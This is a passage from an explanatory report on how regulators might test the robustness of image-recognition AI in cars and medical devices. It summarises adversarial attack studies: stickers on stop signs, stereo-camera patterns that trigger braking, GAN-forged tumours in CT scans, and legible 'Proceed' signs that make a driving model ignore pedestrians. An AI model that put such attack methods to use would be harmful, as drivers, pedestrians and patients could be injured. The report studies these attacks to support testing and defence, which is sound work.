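The maker writes the safety case and wants to sell the product, so it may collect favourable evidence and overlook the rest. This has happened in aviation. A British official inquiry into the 2006 loss of a Nimrod patrol aircraft, which killed 14 people, found that those who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years.

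Assumptions can also remove a hazard from the analysis. The fault-tree study assumes that image processing before the classifier introduces no adversarial changes. That may be reasonable for a study of ordinary failures, but a maker who made the same assumption would never have to report attack results.

An assessor should notice such gaps, but the rules do not guarantee a strong assessor. UL 4600 requires an independent assessor but allows that person to work for the product's maker, according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by a principal contributor to the standard. The assessor mainly checks whether the safety case is complete and traceable, while experts within the development team assess the technical details. The maker does not have to show the safety case to any outsider.

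Requirements also need close reading. Another of Hawkins's is that, where there is no stop sign, the detector must not detect one "with a probability > 99% per frame". This could mean that false detections must occur in fewer than 1% of frames, or that no false detection may have a confidence above 99%. Under the second reading, a detector could label a meaningless pattern "stop" with 98% confidence in every frame and still comply.

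*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) adds that developers must fill in and check existing argument templates for machine learning by hand, which may be impractical for products with many machine-learning components. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) finds a more basic gap. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that somebody has already turned the vehicle's acceptable risk into targets for each component, but nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over.

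Regulators can reduce the first two problems by demanding access to the safety case and paying outside specialists to try to refute its claims. Adversarial testing suits this task because a single failure can refute a claim. Makers can also attach measurable indicators to their claims and track them after sale, as UL 4600 provides. For example, a safety case might predict how often a car will rely on radar to brake for pedestrians its camera missed. If this happens far more often than predicted, the maker must revise the safety case. These measures don't supply the missing component targets, and that gap is the main reason to consider a fixed minimum.

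### A minimum image test inside the safety case

A regulator could require both a safety case and a minimum result on an image test. *Homologation tests protocols & strategy*, a report by Regnier, Piperno and colleagues from a French research project on automated vehicles, describes a similar split, in which one body, LNE, would approve AI components and another, UTAC, would approve the vehicles that contain them. Auditors would examine the training data and the maker's own tests, and the approval body could add secret, randomised scenarios. The report stresses that this body must be competent to judge AI, as it already must be for safety and cybersecurity.

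CertAInty, a Swiss certification project, also puts technical tests inside a broader assessment. *Certification Scheme For Artificial Intelligence Based Systems*, by Billeter, Brunner and colleagues, lists 44 objectives for reliability and 156 ways to show compliance. The checks for difficult inputs and for inputs outside the product's intended use include adversarial attacks. But applicants must choose and justify their own metrics and target values, so the scheme sets no common minimum.

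In *Towards the Certification of AI-based Systems*, from the same project, Denzel, Brunner and colleagues tested a skin-lesion classifier with simulated camera noise and changes in brightness, but not with attacks. Under the stronger combination of the two, mean accuracy was 67.5%, with a reported 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 35 percentage points. That range, from 32.5% to an impossible 102.5%, is too wide to show whether the product met any reasonable minimum.

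A regulator would also have to decide what happens after a failure. If the image test is a strict minimum, a product that fails cannot go on sale, even if another layer would catch every error. A more flexible rule would require the maker to feed the same attacked images into the complete product and show that it still acts safely. For a car, this could mean replaying the images through the camera input on a test bench, sending matching simulated signals to the radar, and checking that the brakes engage. A product with no independent layer, such as a scan reader whose negative results nobody reviews, would still have to pass the image test itself.

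## Whether failing the test predicts failure on the road

A carmaker whose sign reader fails an image test may argue that the failure has little to do with how the car drives. Researchers have tested whether such failures affect driving, using printed signs, detectors running on video from a moving car, simulated drives and production cars. They found it much harder to hide a road sign from a production car than from a research model. However, other kinds of attack, which the image tests described so far would not include, have triggered emergency braking outside simulation.

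### The dispute over stop signs

Early adversarial images existed only as files. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues set out to alter road signs so that they would fool a classifier on a real street, from different angles and distances and in different light. They photographed signs under many conditions and searched for one alteration that worked in all of them. In laboratory and field tests, the altered signs made standard sign classifiers give the attackers' chosen wrong answer at high rates. In one stationary laboratory test, stickers made a classifier label a real stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign, according to a later review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019).

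A car's detector must also find the sign in a street scene, and the sign grows in the picture as the car approaches. In experiments reported in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) found that physical attacks did not disrupt detection from a moving platform. They believed that each pattern worked only at a certain apparent size, so a car would misread the sign from a small range of distances and read it correctly from all others. They expected such attacks to become a curiosity unless someone could build a pattern that worked under most viewing conditions. A follow-up, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), used data that Eykholt's group had shared.

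The "currently" in that title was justified, because in December of the same year *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) presented physical objects that fooled detectors, although the alterations had to be large. The 2019 review concluded that altered road signs were not yet dangerous to detectors, but *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported signs that consistently fooled a commercial car's sign reader in real driving conditions. By then it was clear that a detector could misread a physical sign, but not how often such a misreading would make a car fail to obey the sign.

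### From missed frames to missed stops

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, studied how detection errors affect a car's braking. They printed stop signs carrying three published attacks and filmed them from the driving lane at distances from 45 metres to 4. For each band of distances, they ran at least 400 frames through each of four detectors and recorded how often it found the sign. They then reproduced those rates in a driving simulator. If a detector had missed the sign in 60% of frames at some distance, the simulated car missed it in a random 60% of frames at that distance. The simulated car also tracked objects, planned its path and controlled its brakes, partly with components from Baidu Apollo and OpenPilot, two real driving systems.

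Wang and colleagues tested five pairings of attack and detector on stop signs, with ten runs at each of several speeds from 25 to 35 mph (40 to 56 km/h). No pairing made the car cross the stop line, although one attack had a success rate of 71.2% against the detector alone. The car's tracker keeps a record of an object for several frames after the detector loses it, so an attack must hide the sign long enough for the tracker to drop it before the car reaches its braking distance. At 30 mph that distance is about 15 metres, and between 15 and 20 metres one of the attacks failed to hide the sign from the detector in 90.4% of frames.

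The 71.2% was also inflated. The detector, YOLO v2, never found the unaltered sign beyond 20 metres either, but the score counted all its misses there as successes for the attack. Between 10 and 20 metres, it found the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one. A laboratory that scores only the attacked images could therefore mistake a detector with limited range for one that is vulnerable to attack.

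Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to concentrate on the distances at which a missed sign affects braking. The table covers only speeds at which the simulated car stopped reliably for an unaltered sign.

| Attack and detector | Sign missed, all distances | Sign missed, distances critical for braking | Runs in which the car crossed the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLO v2, original | 71.2% | 33.1% | 0% at 25 mph |
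| FTE, YOLO v3, original | 53.3% | 33.8% | 0% at 25 and 30 mph |
| FTE, YOLO v5, original | 41.0% | 26.6% | 0% at 25, 30 and 35 mph |
| RP2, YOLO v2, redesigned | 87.8% | 84.6% | 100% at 25 mph |
| FTE, YOLO v3, redesigned | 70.4% | 65.6% | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 mph |
| FTE, YOLO v5, redesigned | 62.3% | 57.4% | 0% at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph, 100% at 35 mph |

The score over all distances predicts the last column poorly. An attack that scored 71.2% never made the car run the sign, while one that scored 62.3% did so in every run at 35 mph. The score over the critical distances is a better predictor, since attacks below 34% caused no violations and those above 57% caused many. Six rows are limited evidence, and the redesign targeted exactly those distances, but the results suggest that a laboratory could make an image test more predictive by giving most weight to the distances at which the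 car has to decide whether to brake.

The same detector can be safe in one car and dangerous in another. The team repeated the original attack on YOLO v5 at 35 mph with different tracker and brake settings. When the car braked at 6 metres per second squared, it always stopped in time. When it braked at 3.4, it ran the sign in 20% of runs with one tracker setting and 50% with another. A car's stopping distance is v²/2a, where v is its speed and a its deceleration, so the car needed about 20 metres to stop with firm braking and 36 with gentle braking. The attack hid the sign in at least 96% of frames beyond 30 metres but in only 12% between 20 and 25 metres. With gentle braking, the car therefore had to detect the sign at a distance where the attack almost always hid it, while with firm braking it could still stop after coming close enough to detect the sign in most frames.

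The results for pedestrians were worse, even with the original attacks. When a pedestrian wore a T-shirt printed with a published pattern, the simulated car hit them in about 47% of runs on average. Redesigning the attack raised this to about 82%.

### Production cars that remember signs

Some of the same researchers next tested commercial cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024). They borrowed or rented four models from 2023 and 2024, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. One car recognised stop signs, two recognised speed limits and one recognised both, which made five pairings of car and sign. The team tried three published attacks on each pairing and prepared each attack on two research detectors, because the cars' own software was secret. They ran each of the 30 resulting combinations three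 times. An attack succeeded if the car's display failed to show the sign when the driver needed it.

Twenty-eight of the 30 combinations never worked. The other two hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% that the original papers had reported when they transferred their attacks between research models. Nor did those papers' figures predict which attack would work:

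| Attack | Success reported on other research models | Successful combinations on production cars |
|---|---|---|
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |

Part of the explanation may be that many cars keep signs in memory. The team showed each parked car a sign for one to three seconds, took it away, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present in every trial. Ordinary object tracking typically drops an object within three seconds, but these cars kept the sign until they had passed its position.

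Memory changes the arithmetic of an attack. Suppose the approach to a sign gives the car m separate chances to detect it, and the attack works on each with probability x. To hide the sign, the attack must work every time. To make the car report a sign that isn't there, it needs to work only once:

chance of hiding a real sign = xᵐ

chance of creating a false sign = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

With x = 0.5 and five chances, the attacker hides a real sign 3% of the time but creates a false one 97% of the time. Wang and colleagues applied formulas of this kind to measurements on research detectors, and the success rate of one white-box hiding attack fell from 56.8% to 6.6%. For SIB, which has both a hiding and a creating version, they estimated that transferred attacks would hide a sign 12.4% of the time and create a false one 64.2% of the time.

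Sign memory therefore affects the choice of test images. A pattern that makes a car see a sign where people see none is the physical counterpart of an unrecognisable image, and fooling a car with sign memory this way may take only a second. A pass mark based on hidden signs would then overstate the danger, while one based on false signs might understate it. However, the commercial test included only hiding attacks, so it did not confirm the prediction about false signs on production cars. The formulas also assume that the car's chances to detect a sign are independent. If a sticker instead works or fails for the whole approach, hiding succeeds 50% of the time in the example above, not 3%.

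Sign memory cannot fully explain why attacks failed either. The one car without it resisted all six combinations the team tried, and the two successful attacks both fooled a car that had it. Wang and colleagues call memory only "one potential major factor". Many of the attacks may have failed because the cars' secret networks differ from the research detectors, and a white-box test would remove that protection.

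The test conditions also favoured the cars. For safety, the team drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. Covering 50 metres takes about 22 seconds at that speed and about three seconds at 35 mph, so the cars had roughly seven times as long to spot each sign as they would on a city street. Three failed runs are weak evidence about any single combination, because an attack that works 63% of the time would still fail all three runs about 5% of the time. Together, the 84 failed runs are much stronger evidence that these attacks do not work on production cars in general.

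### Patterns and lights that reach the car

Some attacks published in 2026 bypass the labelling of objects altogether. Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, studied stereo cameras, which judge distance by comparing pictures from two lenses side by side. The software finds the same point in both pictures and measures how far it has shifted:

distance = focal length × gap between lenses / shift

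If a stereo camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels and its lenses are 0.12 metres apart, a fence 10 metres away shifts by 12 pixels between the two images. If the fence's slats repeat every 4 pixels, a shift of 16 pixels will match almost as well, and the software may place the fence at 7.5 metres.

Bhupathiraju and colleagues found that simple repeating patterns could make one commercial camera place an obstacle up to 20 metres too far away or 12 metres too close. Conventional algorithms and neural networks were both vulnerable. In real driving, a half-second attack triggered emergency braking in a widely used driving framework, and in simulation the attack worked at up to 40 km/h. According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a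 vehicle and used a real vehicle at a closed test site. Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, stresses that ordinary striped objects such as fences can cause the same error without an attacker.

Xing, Cao and colleagues (2025) found in *DepthVanish* that simply repeated textures that mislead stereo software when applied digitally perform poorly as physical patches. Still, the braking result is the clearest sign so far that a visual pattern can change what a vehicle does. An image test for classifiers would not detect this error, because the car could label everything in the scene correctly and still brake after misjudging a distance.

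The evidence on pulsed light doesn't show whether it affects braking. Many cameras handle scenes with both bright and dark areas by taking several exposures in quick succession and merging them. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) used a flashing light to make the exposures inconsistent, which darkened, overexposed or otherwise spoiled the merged picture on a range of cameras. They also tested a comma 3X, a device that runs OpenPilot, in a parked car with the light 3 metres ahead. In 23 of 100 frames, the area around a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness. OpenPilot's screen normally showed a green path when the road was clear and a red one when an object blocked the way, but under the flashing light it showed neither.

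Domeke and colleagues say that these results do not establish a failure of detection, planning or control. They also chose a favourable position for the light. In the same tests, a speed limit sign and a pedestrian became brighter, with glare around them, and in simulated daylight the attack barely changed the picture. The experiment shows that someone outside a car can degrade its camera image by far more than the usual perturbation limits allow, but it is unknown whether a moving car would then fail to stop.

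A test limited to unrecognisable images and slightly altered pictures would also leave out legible signs that mislead driving models able to read text. In one study, such signs, including one that read "Proceed", made an autonomous driving system ignore pedestrians in 81.8% of cases, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The researchers used simulations and a miniature robotic car (The Drive, 2026), so the figure does not describe any car on the road.

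### Thirty-one million patterns and one Toyota

Most tests of complete driving systems take place in simulation because it is cheaper and safer, as Tsuruoka and colleagues note in a demonstration listed in USENIX's *VehicleSec '25 Demo and Poster Session* (2025). Some work close to regulators also uses simulation. Gao attacked sign detection and classification this way in *Adversarial Attacks against the Perception System of Autonomous Vehicles*, a master's thesis supported by the Dutch vehicle authority RDW. Gao concluded that minor changes cause errors and that vehicle rules have significant gaps. The first conclusion is only about the perception software, and showing that the gaps in the rules lead to accidents would take further evidence.

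*Project noRecognition* (Paganini, 2026) describes a search for patterns on clothes and cars that stop software from recognising what surveillance cameras record. The project has tried 31 million patterns, with promising results but "significant gaps between simulation and real-world use". Its founder, the cybersecurity specialist Bill Swearingen, told Fast Company Middle East (2026) that he had beaten every model he had tested, but that a pattern that beats one model often fails against several others.

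In the first public trial, in August 2026, Swearingen and the media company Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with a pattern and drove it past a Flock surveillance camera. Before the video of the test came out, TechSpot reported that Swearingen said they had proved the pattern effective. A single car passing one camera cannot establish a success rate, and a test on a surveillance camera does not show whether a vehicle would brake.

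Searching through so many candidates can make the winning pattern look more effective than it is. In an invented example, 31 million patterns each fool a detector half the time, and a simulation tests each one on 100 pictures. By luck alone, the highest-scoring pattern would fool the detector on about 77% of its pictures. On fresh pictures it would drop back to about 50%, even if the simulation reproduced the street perfectly. A laboratory that searches for the most effective pattern faces the same problem. It should measure the winning pattern again on pictures not used in the search, and then test a printed copy in front of the product's own camera.

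### False braking without an attacker

Cars also make mistakes when nobody is trying to fool them. The American regulator NHTSA has investigated several car models that braked for no apparent reason. The Tesla figures below come from NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), which closed the Tesla investigation. The figures for the larger Honda case come from Carrier Management (2024), an insurance publication, and those for the smaller one come from NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*.

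| Models | Vehicles | Reports | Crashes | Incidents with injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Y | 695,000 | about 25,900 | 0 | 0 |
| Honda Accord and CR-V | about 3 million | 2,876 | 47 | 93 |
| Honda Insight and Passport | 295,125 | 475 | 3 | 3 |

Tesla's cars generated about one report for every 27 vehicles and no recorded crashes. The larger Honda case had about one report for every 1,000 vehicles but 47 crashes that may be related. The two companies' figures are not strictly comparable, because most of the Tesla reports came from the manufacturer and drivers differ in how readily they complain. Even so, the contrast suggests that the number of errors is not a reliable measure of harm, which also depends on how hard the car brakes, for how long, and how close the next car is.

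NHTSA opened an investigation into unexpected braking in Tesla cars in February 2022, after receiving 354 complaints, according to its *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022). Tesla released software updates early that year, and reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). NHTSA closed the case after finding that the cars had stayed in their lanes and that the gap to the vehicle behind had not shrunk enough to cause a collision. A classifier test before sale might have flagged these cars, but it could not have shown that the braking was mild.

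The published figures include neither the number of these events that began with a misread image nor the number of times the system worked properly. A car can also brake needlessly because of a radar echo, a poor distance estimate or a bad prediction of where another car will go. NHTSA came closer to a true rate when it investigated a Tesla feature that drives the car to its owner. It identified 159 incidents, 97 of them crashes, in what Electrek (2026) quotes as "millions of sessions". If that means at least two million, there was at most about one known incident per 12,000 sessions.

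### A study linking scores to incidents

None of these experiments or investigations compares the robustness scores of different products with their incident rates on the road. Without that comparison, a regulator cannot tell whether a given pass mark would prevent any accidents, or how many.

The most direct study would test every product the same way before sale and then follow it in use. The laboratory would record accuracy on unaltered images, worst-case robustness at several perturbation limits, and how often the product accepts unrecognisable images. Each manufacturer would report the distance driven with each software version, every instance of hard braking, and every missed sign or pedestrian it could identify. Reviewers who did not know the test scores would decide which events began with a perception error.

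It would be better to start by studying false braking rather than crashes, because it is more common. Suppose one product brakes falsely once per million kilometres and another twice. By a standard formula, a study needs about 24 million kilometres of driving from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For each product, two thousand cars could cover that in a year at 12,000 kilometres each. If crashes were a thousand times rarer than false braking, the same comparison would take two million cars for each product.

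The number of products is a tighter constraint, because the study would need about 29 to have an 80% chance of detecting a moderate correlation of 0.5 between scores and incident rates. Many carmakers may buy their camera systems from the same few suppliers, and two cars with the same detector do not count as two independent results. The analysis would also have to allow for differences in weather, roads and drivers. Above all, it should check whether the attack scores predict anything that accuracy on ordinary images does not. If they don't, the regulator could use the simpler test.

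A cheaper study could use a single product. Researchers would collect camera frames from just before 500 false braking events and from 500 ordinary moments on similar roads, then measure the smallest change to each frame that would make the detector report an obstacle. If a tiny change was enough in 60% of the frames before false braking but only 20% of the others, fragile frames would have six times the odds of coming before false braking. That would be good evidence that weakness under attack and natural errors have a common source. Some of the necessary records already exist. American Honda has answered NHTSA's questions about overpasses, steel plates, debris and traffic at the scene, and about the braking events stored in the car.

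Software updates offer another way to check whether test results predict incidents. When a manufacturer retrains its detector, the cars and most of their drivers stay the same, so a change in incidents is easier to attribute to the software. Tesla's falling complaint numbers are consistent with such an effect, but they cannot validate an image test without robustness scores from before and after the updates. Complaints may also fall because drivers get used to a fault or stop reporting it.

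All of these designs would test whether robustness scores predict ordinary errors. They would reveal little about sabotage, which may be too rare to appear in the data until someone attempts it on a large scale. The best available evidence about sabotage would come from testing complete cars on a closed track at normal speeds, with testers who know how the car tracks objects and stores them in memory and can adapt their attacks to it.

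## Whether failing the test predicts harm to patients

Medical images reach the software by a more controlled route than road scenes do. Staff take them in standard positions with the hospital's own equipment, and a clinician often looks at the image before acting on the software's answer. Tampering with a scan requires a motive and access to the hospital's systems, or at least to the camera. An adversarial test measures only whether the software misreads an altered image, but an attack harms a patient only if the image also gets into the system, nobody notices the error, and the error changes the treatment.

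The controlled conditions of medical imaging also help attackers, because a change to a chest X-ray has to work only once, on an image taken in a predictable way, whereas a sticker on a stop sign has to work from many distances and in changing light.

### Three classifiers and the motive of fraud

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) argued that medicine was unusually exposed to attack. They built three classifiers modelled on well-known medical systems and attacked each with projected gradient descent, using changes too small for people to see. For the black-box version of the attack, they prepared the images on a separately trained network of the same design. A shorter version of the paper appeared in *Science* in 2019.

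| Task | Accuracy on unaltered images | White-box attack | Black-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina | 91.0% | 0% | 0.01% |
| Collapsed lung in chest X-rays | 94.9% | 0% | 15.1% |
| Melanoma in photographs of skin | 87.6% | 0% | 37.9% |

Under the white-box attack, the average confidence in the wrong answers was 100%, so no confidence threshold would have caught them.

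Finlayson and colleagues also made visible patches that work on any image. These cut accuracy below 1% in the white-box setting and below 10% in the black-box one. With control patches, cut from the images that the network had classified most confidently, accuracy stayed between 67.5% and 92.1%. An eye doctor could attach an adversarial patch to the camera lens without touching a computer. Among other defences, the team suggests that the scanner store a digital fingerprint of each image when it is taken, which would reveal later changes to the file. The fingerprint would not reveal a patch on the lens, although anyone who looked at the photograph would probably see it.

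The motives for adversarial attacks on medical software are mostly financial. A dermatologist might alter photographs so that an insurer's software approves needless surgery. An insurer might alter eye photographs so that software rejects operations the insurer would otherwise pay for, and a drug company might alter the scans that measure whether tumours shrank in a trial. These scenarios are hypothetical, and they assume that software will come to approve claims and judge trials. Fraud also happens without adversarial images. Finlayson and colleagues mention a Florida dermatologist who went to prison for 22 years after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures.

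The scenarios do show that the products deserving most attention are those that decide, without a radiologist's check, who gets an operation or which scans nobody reads. If a radiologist reads every scan, they can still see the tumour after an invisible change to the image, and the software's "no tumour" will look wrong.

### Tumours added and removed

Some attackers would change what the picture shows, and then a doctor's review may not help. Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019), in *CT-GAN*, added lung cancer to some CT scans and removed it from others. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces fake images and gets better at it as a second network learns to tell them from real ones. Their program cuts a small block out of the three-dimensional scan, fills it with diseased or healthy tissue, and pastes it back with noise added to hide the join.

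Three radiologists diagnosed 70 altered scans and 30 genuine ones. They found cancer in 99% of the scans with an added tumour and declared the patient healthy in 94% of the scans with a tumour removed. Even after they learned about the attack, they misdiagnosed 60% of the scans with added tumours and 87% of those with tumours removed. A leading screening model got every altered scan wrong.

The team also showed that an attacker could gain access to scans. In a covert security test, they connected a device to a working hospital's CT scanner, then intercepted and altered the images. A quick search found 1,849 medical image servers reachable from the internet.

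In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier on mammograms from 1,284 women, then trained two GAN-based generators, one to insert cancerous tissue and one to remove it. The classifier had correctly identified 44 images with cancer and 319 without. When the generators altered these images, the classifier changed its answer on 42 of the 44 (95.5%) and 209 of the 319 (65.5%), or 69.1% overall.

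A classifier that reports a convincing forged tumour has described the picture correctly, so 69.1% is not a failure rate. Zhou and colleagues' model separated cancer from normal tissue with an AUROC of 0.82 on the real images and 0.94 on the forgeries, counting the forged diagnosis as the right one. The forgeries apparently showed the signs of disease, or their absence, more clearly than the real images did. Making the classifier more resistant to small pixel changes would not solve this, and a better cancer detector might misdiagnose more forgeries.

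Five breast radiologists also judged whether images were real or altered. They first judged 436 images, half of them altered. They then studied 100 pairs, each showing an original beside its altered version, and judged 440 new images.

| Years of experience | Fakes spotted before training | Fakes spotted after | Real images recognised before | Real images recognised after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
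| 13 | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 7 | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| Less than 1 | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

Training helped two of the five radiologists, but it also made one of them doubt more real images. They did not make diagnoses, so these figures do not show how many women would have had the wrong treatment. The radiologists also saw single images, whereas in a clinic they can often compare a mammogram with the same woman's earlier ones.

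Newer image generators have made forgery easier, since anyone can now generate an X-ray by describing it in plain language. According to *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, 17 radiologists took part in a study with 264 X-rays, half of them synthetic. Only 41% of the radiologists noticed AI-generated images unprompted. Once the radiologists knew some images were synthetic, their average accuracy was 75%. Those fakes were entirely synthetic. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also had generators add disease to a real, healthy X-ray, which is closer to tampering. Four radiologists spotted 34% of the altered images, compared with 56% of the images generated from text alone. They wrongly called 7.6% of genuine X-rays fake.

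These rates are far too poor for routine screening. Suppose someone has altered one X-ray in 10,000. Radiologists with the error rates in the last study would raise about 760 false alarms per 10,000 X-rays and have a 34% chance of spotting the altered one, or more than 2,000 false alarms for each forgery caught. The RSNA release recommends attaching a digital signature when the scanner takes the picture, which is a much better defence. The signature is part of the hospital's systems, so testing the classifier would not show whether it was there.

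### An attack on a CT quality check

Medical software can affect patients without diagnosing anything. Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, attacked a program that predicts how well people can see faint objects in a CT scan. Hospitals could use such a program to find the lowest radiation dose that still gives a usable picture. If its scores are too low, patients may get more radiation than they need. If its scores are too high, doctors may get scans that don't show small tumours.

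The images showed a plastic block that stands in for a patient and contains cylinders 3 to 7 millimetres wide. Human observers had rated each image from 0 (no object) to 3 (object certainly present) and marked where they saw an object. The network had learned to reproduce both the ratings and the locations. The team had full access to the network. A single gradient step changed the rating in up to about 75% of images. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest image change that works, succeeded on 52% of ratings and 55% of locations.

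They then retrained the network on new adversarial images generated at each stage of training. An earlier attempt with a stored set of such images had not helped. After retraining, the Carlini–Wagner attack changed only 7% of the ratings, or 12.5% when the training also covered location. Retraining made no statistically significant difference to how accurately the network detected and located the cylinders in its normal task.

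The improvement was partial. Single-step attacks almost never worked now when the changes were very small, but they still succeeded about 60% of the time when the changes were larger. The problem would have looked nearly solved to a regulator who tested only with the Carlini–Wagner attack. The success rates may overstate the danger, because a shift from "probably present" to "certainly present" counts as much as a shift from 3 to 0.

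Attackers would seem to have little reason to target a quality check on a plastic block, so the study is more useful as a measure of sensitivity to small disturbances than as a security warning. Balli and colleagues attacked a research model, as Finlayson, Mirsky and Zhou had before them, and none of these teams tested a device on sale. Attacks that often fooled research detectors rarely fooled production cars. Medical devices might also resist attacks better than research models, or they might not, and most public FDA summaries contain no evidence of robustness that would help settle the question.

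### New hospitals and new scanners

Medical software often performs worse when it moves to a new hospital, which may have a different make of scanner, different settings, or patients of different ages and backgrounds. *TRUST* (2026), which reviews the problem for breast screening, cites evidence that differences between imaging systems reduce performance across institutions, and that models can pick up features of a site that are unrelated to the disease. Traces of the original data set can remain detectable even after researchers process all the images in the same way.

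An adversarial test could be useful even where nobody attacks the system, if models that resist attacks also work better at hospitals they were not trained on. Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) provide the most direct evidence in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*. They trained networks to find tumours in tissue images from four hospitals and tested them on images from a fifth, with and without attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 2/255. They trained one network in the ordinary way and two with different forms of adversarial training, which includes attacked images in the training data.

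| Training | Accuracy, original hospitals | Accuracy, new hospital | Under attack, original hospitals | Under attack, new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.5% | 93.6% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 95.3% | 91.4% | 83.3% | 61.0% |
| Adversarial (TRADES) | 93.6% | 90.5% | 85.9% | 67.6% |

Ranking the three networks by their scores under attack exactly reverses their ranking by accuracy on unaltered images at the new hospital. The reversal may be luck, because accuracy there varied by about two percentage points between training runs. Still, a test with scores ranging from 0% to 68% should separate good products from bad ones, but these three networks were almost equally accurate at the new hospital. A pass mark of 50% under attack would have banned the network with the highest measured accuracy there.

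The attack score was also lower at the new hospital. Both adversarially trained networks would have passed an 80% mark on images from the original hospitals but fallen far short of it on images from the new one. A laboratory that tests with the maker's own images will therefore tend to overestimate how well the product resists attack elsewhere.

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, got a more encouraging result. They compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on five sets of medical images, then degraded the images with noise, blur, compression and changes in contrast. The adversarially trained networks did better on the degraded images from four of the five sets, sometimes by a wide margin. On retinal scans, their accuracy averaged over the classes was 60.9%. The ordinary networks' was 27.7%, barely better than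 guessing among four classes. On tissue images, the figures were 45.8% and 24.9%.

An experiment in the same study offers an explanation. The team altered training images slightly so that a network would give them a randomly chosen wrong label, then relabelled the images to match. To a doctor, the pictures would look unchanged and the labels would look like nonsense. Yet a new network trained only on these images classified 59.2% of ordinary tissue images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. The first network must therefore have been using faint patterns that correlate with the disease but that people cannot see. These patterns help on clean images, but attacks and image noise can easily destroy them. Adversarial training makes a network rely on them less, which also explains why it lowered accuracy on clean images by 2 to 12 percentage points.

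The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because noise and blur alter many pixels slightly, as an attack does, while a new hospital may stain its tissue differently or see different patients. Mouton and colleagues used images of only 32 by 32 pixels and simulated every disturbance, and they say that images from independent sources would be a useful further test. They also did not train the ordinary networks on degraded images, which might have closed much of the gap.

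That simpler remedy worked well in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2025), which compared seven ways of training networks for chest X-rays, mammograms and lung ultrasound, although two of the methods failed on ultrasound. On X-rays, plain adversarial training gave the best results under strong attack, but the network's confidence scores became much less reliable when the contrast changed. The networks that coped best with the new contrast had seen such changes in training, but they were more vulnerable to attack. A combined method came first or second on most measures. How well a network copes with a contrast change therefore seems to depend mostly on whether its makers trained it for one, which an attack score does not measure.

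Research on everyday photographs, which covers many more models, also gives little reason to expect a general link. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) compared models' resistance to attacks and artificial corruptions with their performance on new sets of real photographs, after allowing for ordinary accuracy. Most of the correlations were weak, and they ranged from −0.26 to 0.61. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) found that adversarially trained models relied more on misleading cues such as the background, and lost more accuracy than other models when objects appeared against unusual backgrounds or at odd angles. Poor positioning of a patient is a similar change, so a scan-reading model that resists attacks well could conceivably handle it worse, but neither study measured this.

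Ordinary performance may predict harm to patients better than adversarial tests do. *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing* (2021) tested programs that reconstruct MRI images from incomplete data. Every method did worse on knee scans from another source, and when it moved from brains to knees, but the methods that did best on familiar data also tended to do best on the new data. To learn how a program that reads scans will perform in other hospitals, a regulator should test it on images from other hospitals. Most research doesn't meet that standard. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues cite a review of 516 studies of medical imaging AI in which fewer than 6% included outside data.

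### Eye photographs that software refuses to grade

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, so screening programmes photograph patients' eyes to catch the damage early. In April 2018 the FDA authorised software that diagnoses this damage without a clinician. Since no doctor checks its results, the software needs to detect and reject blurred or badly lit photographs.

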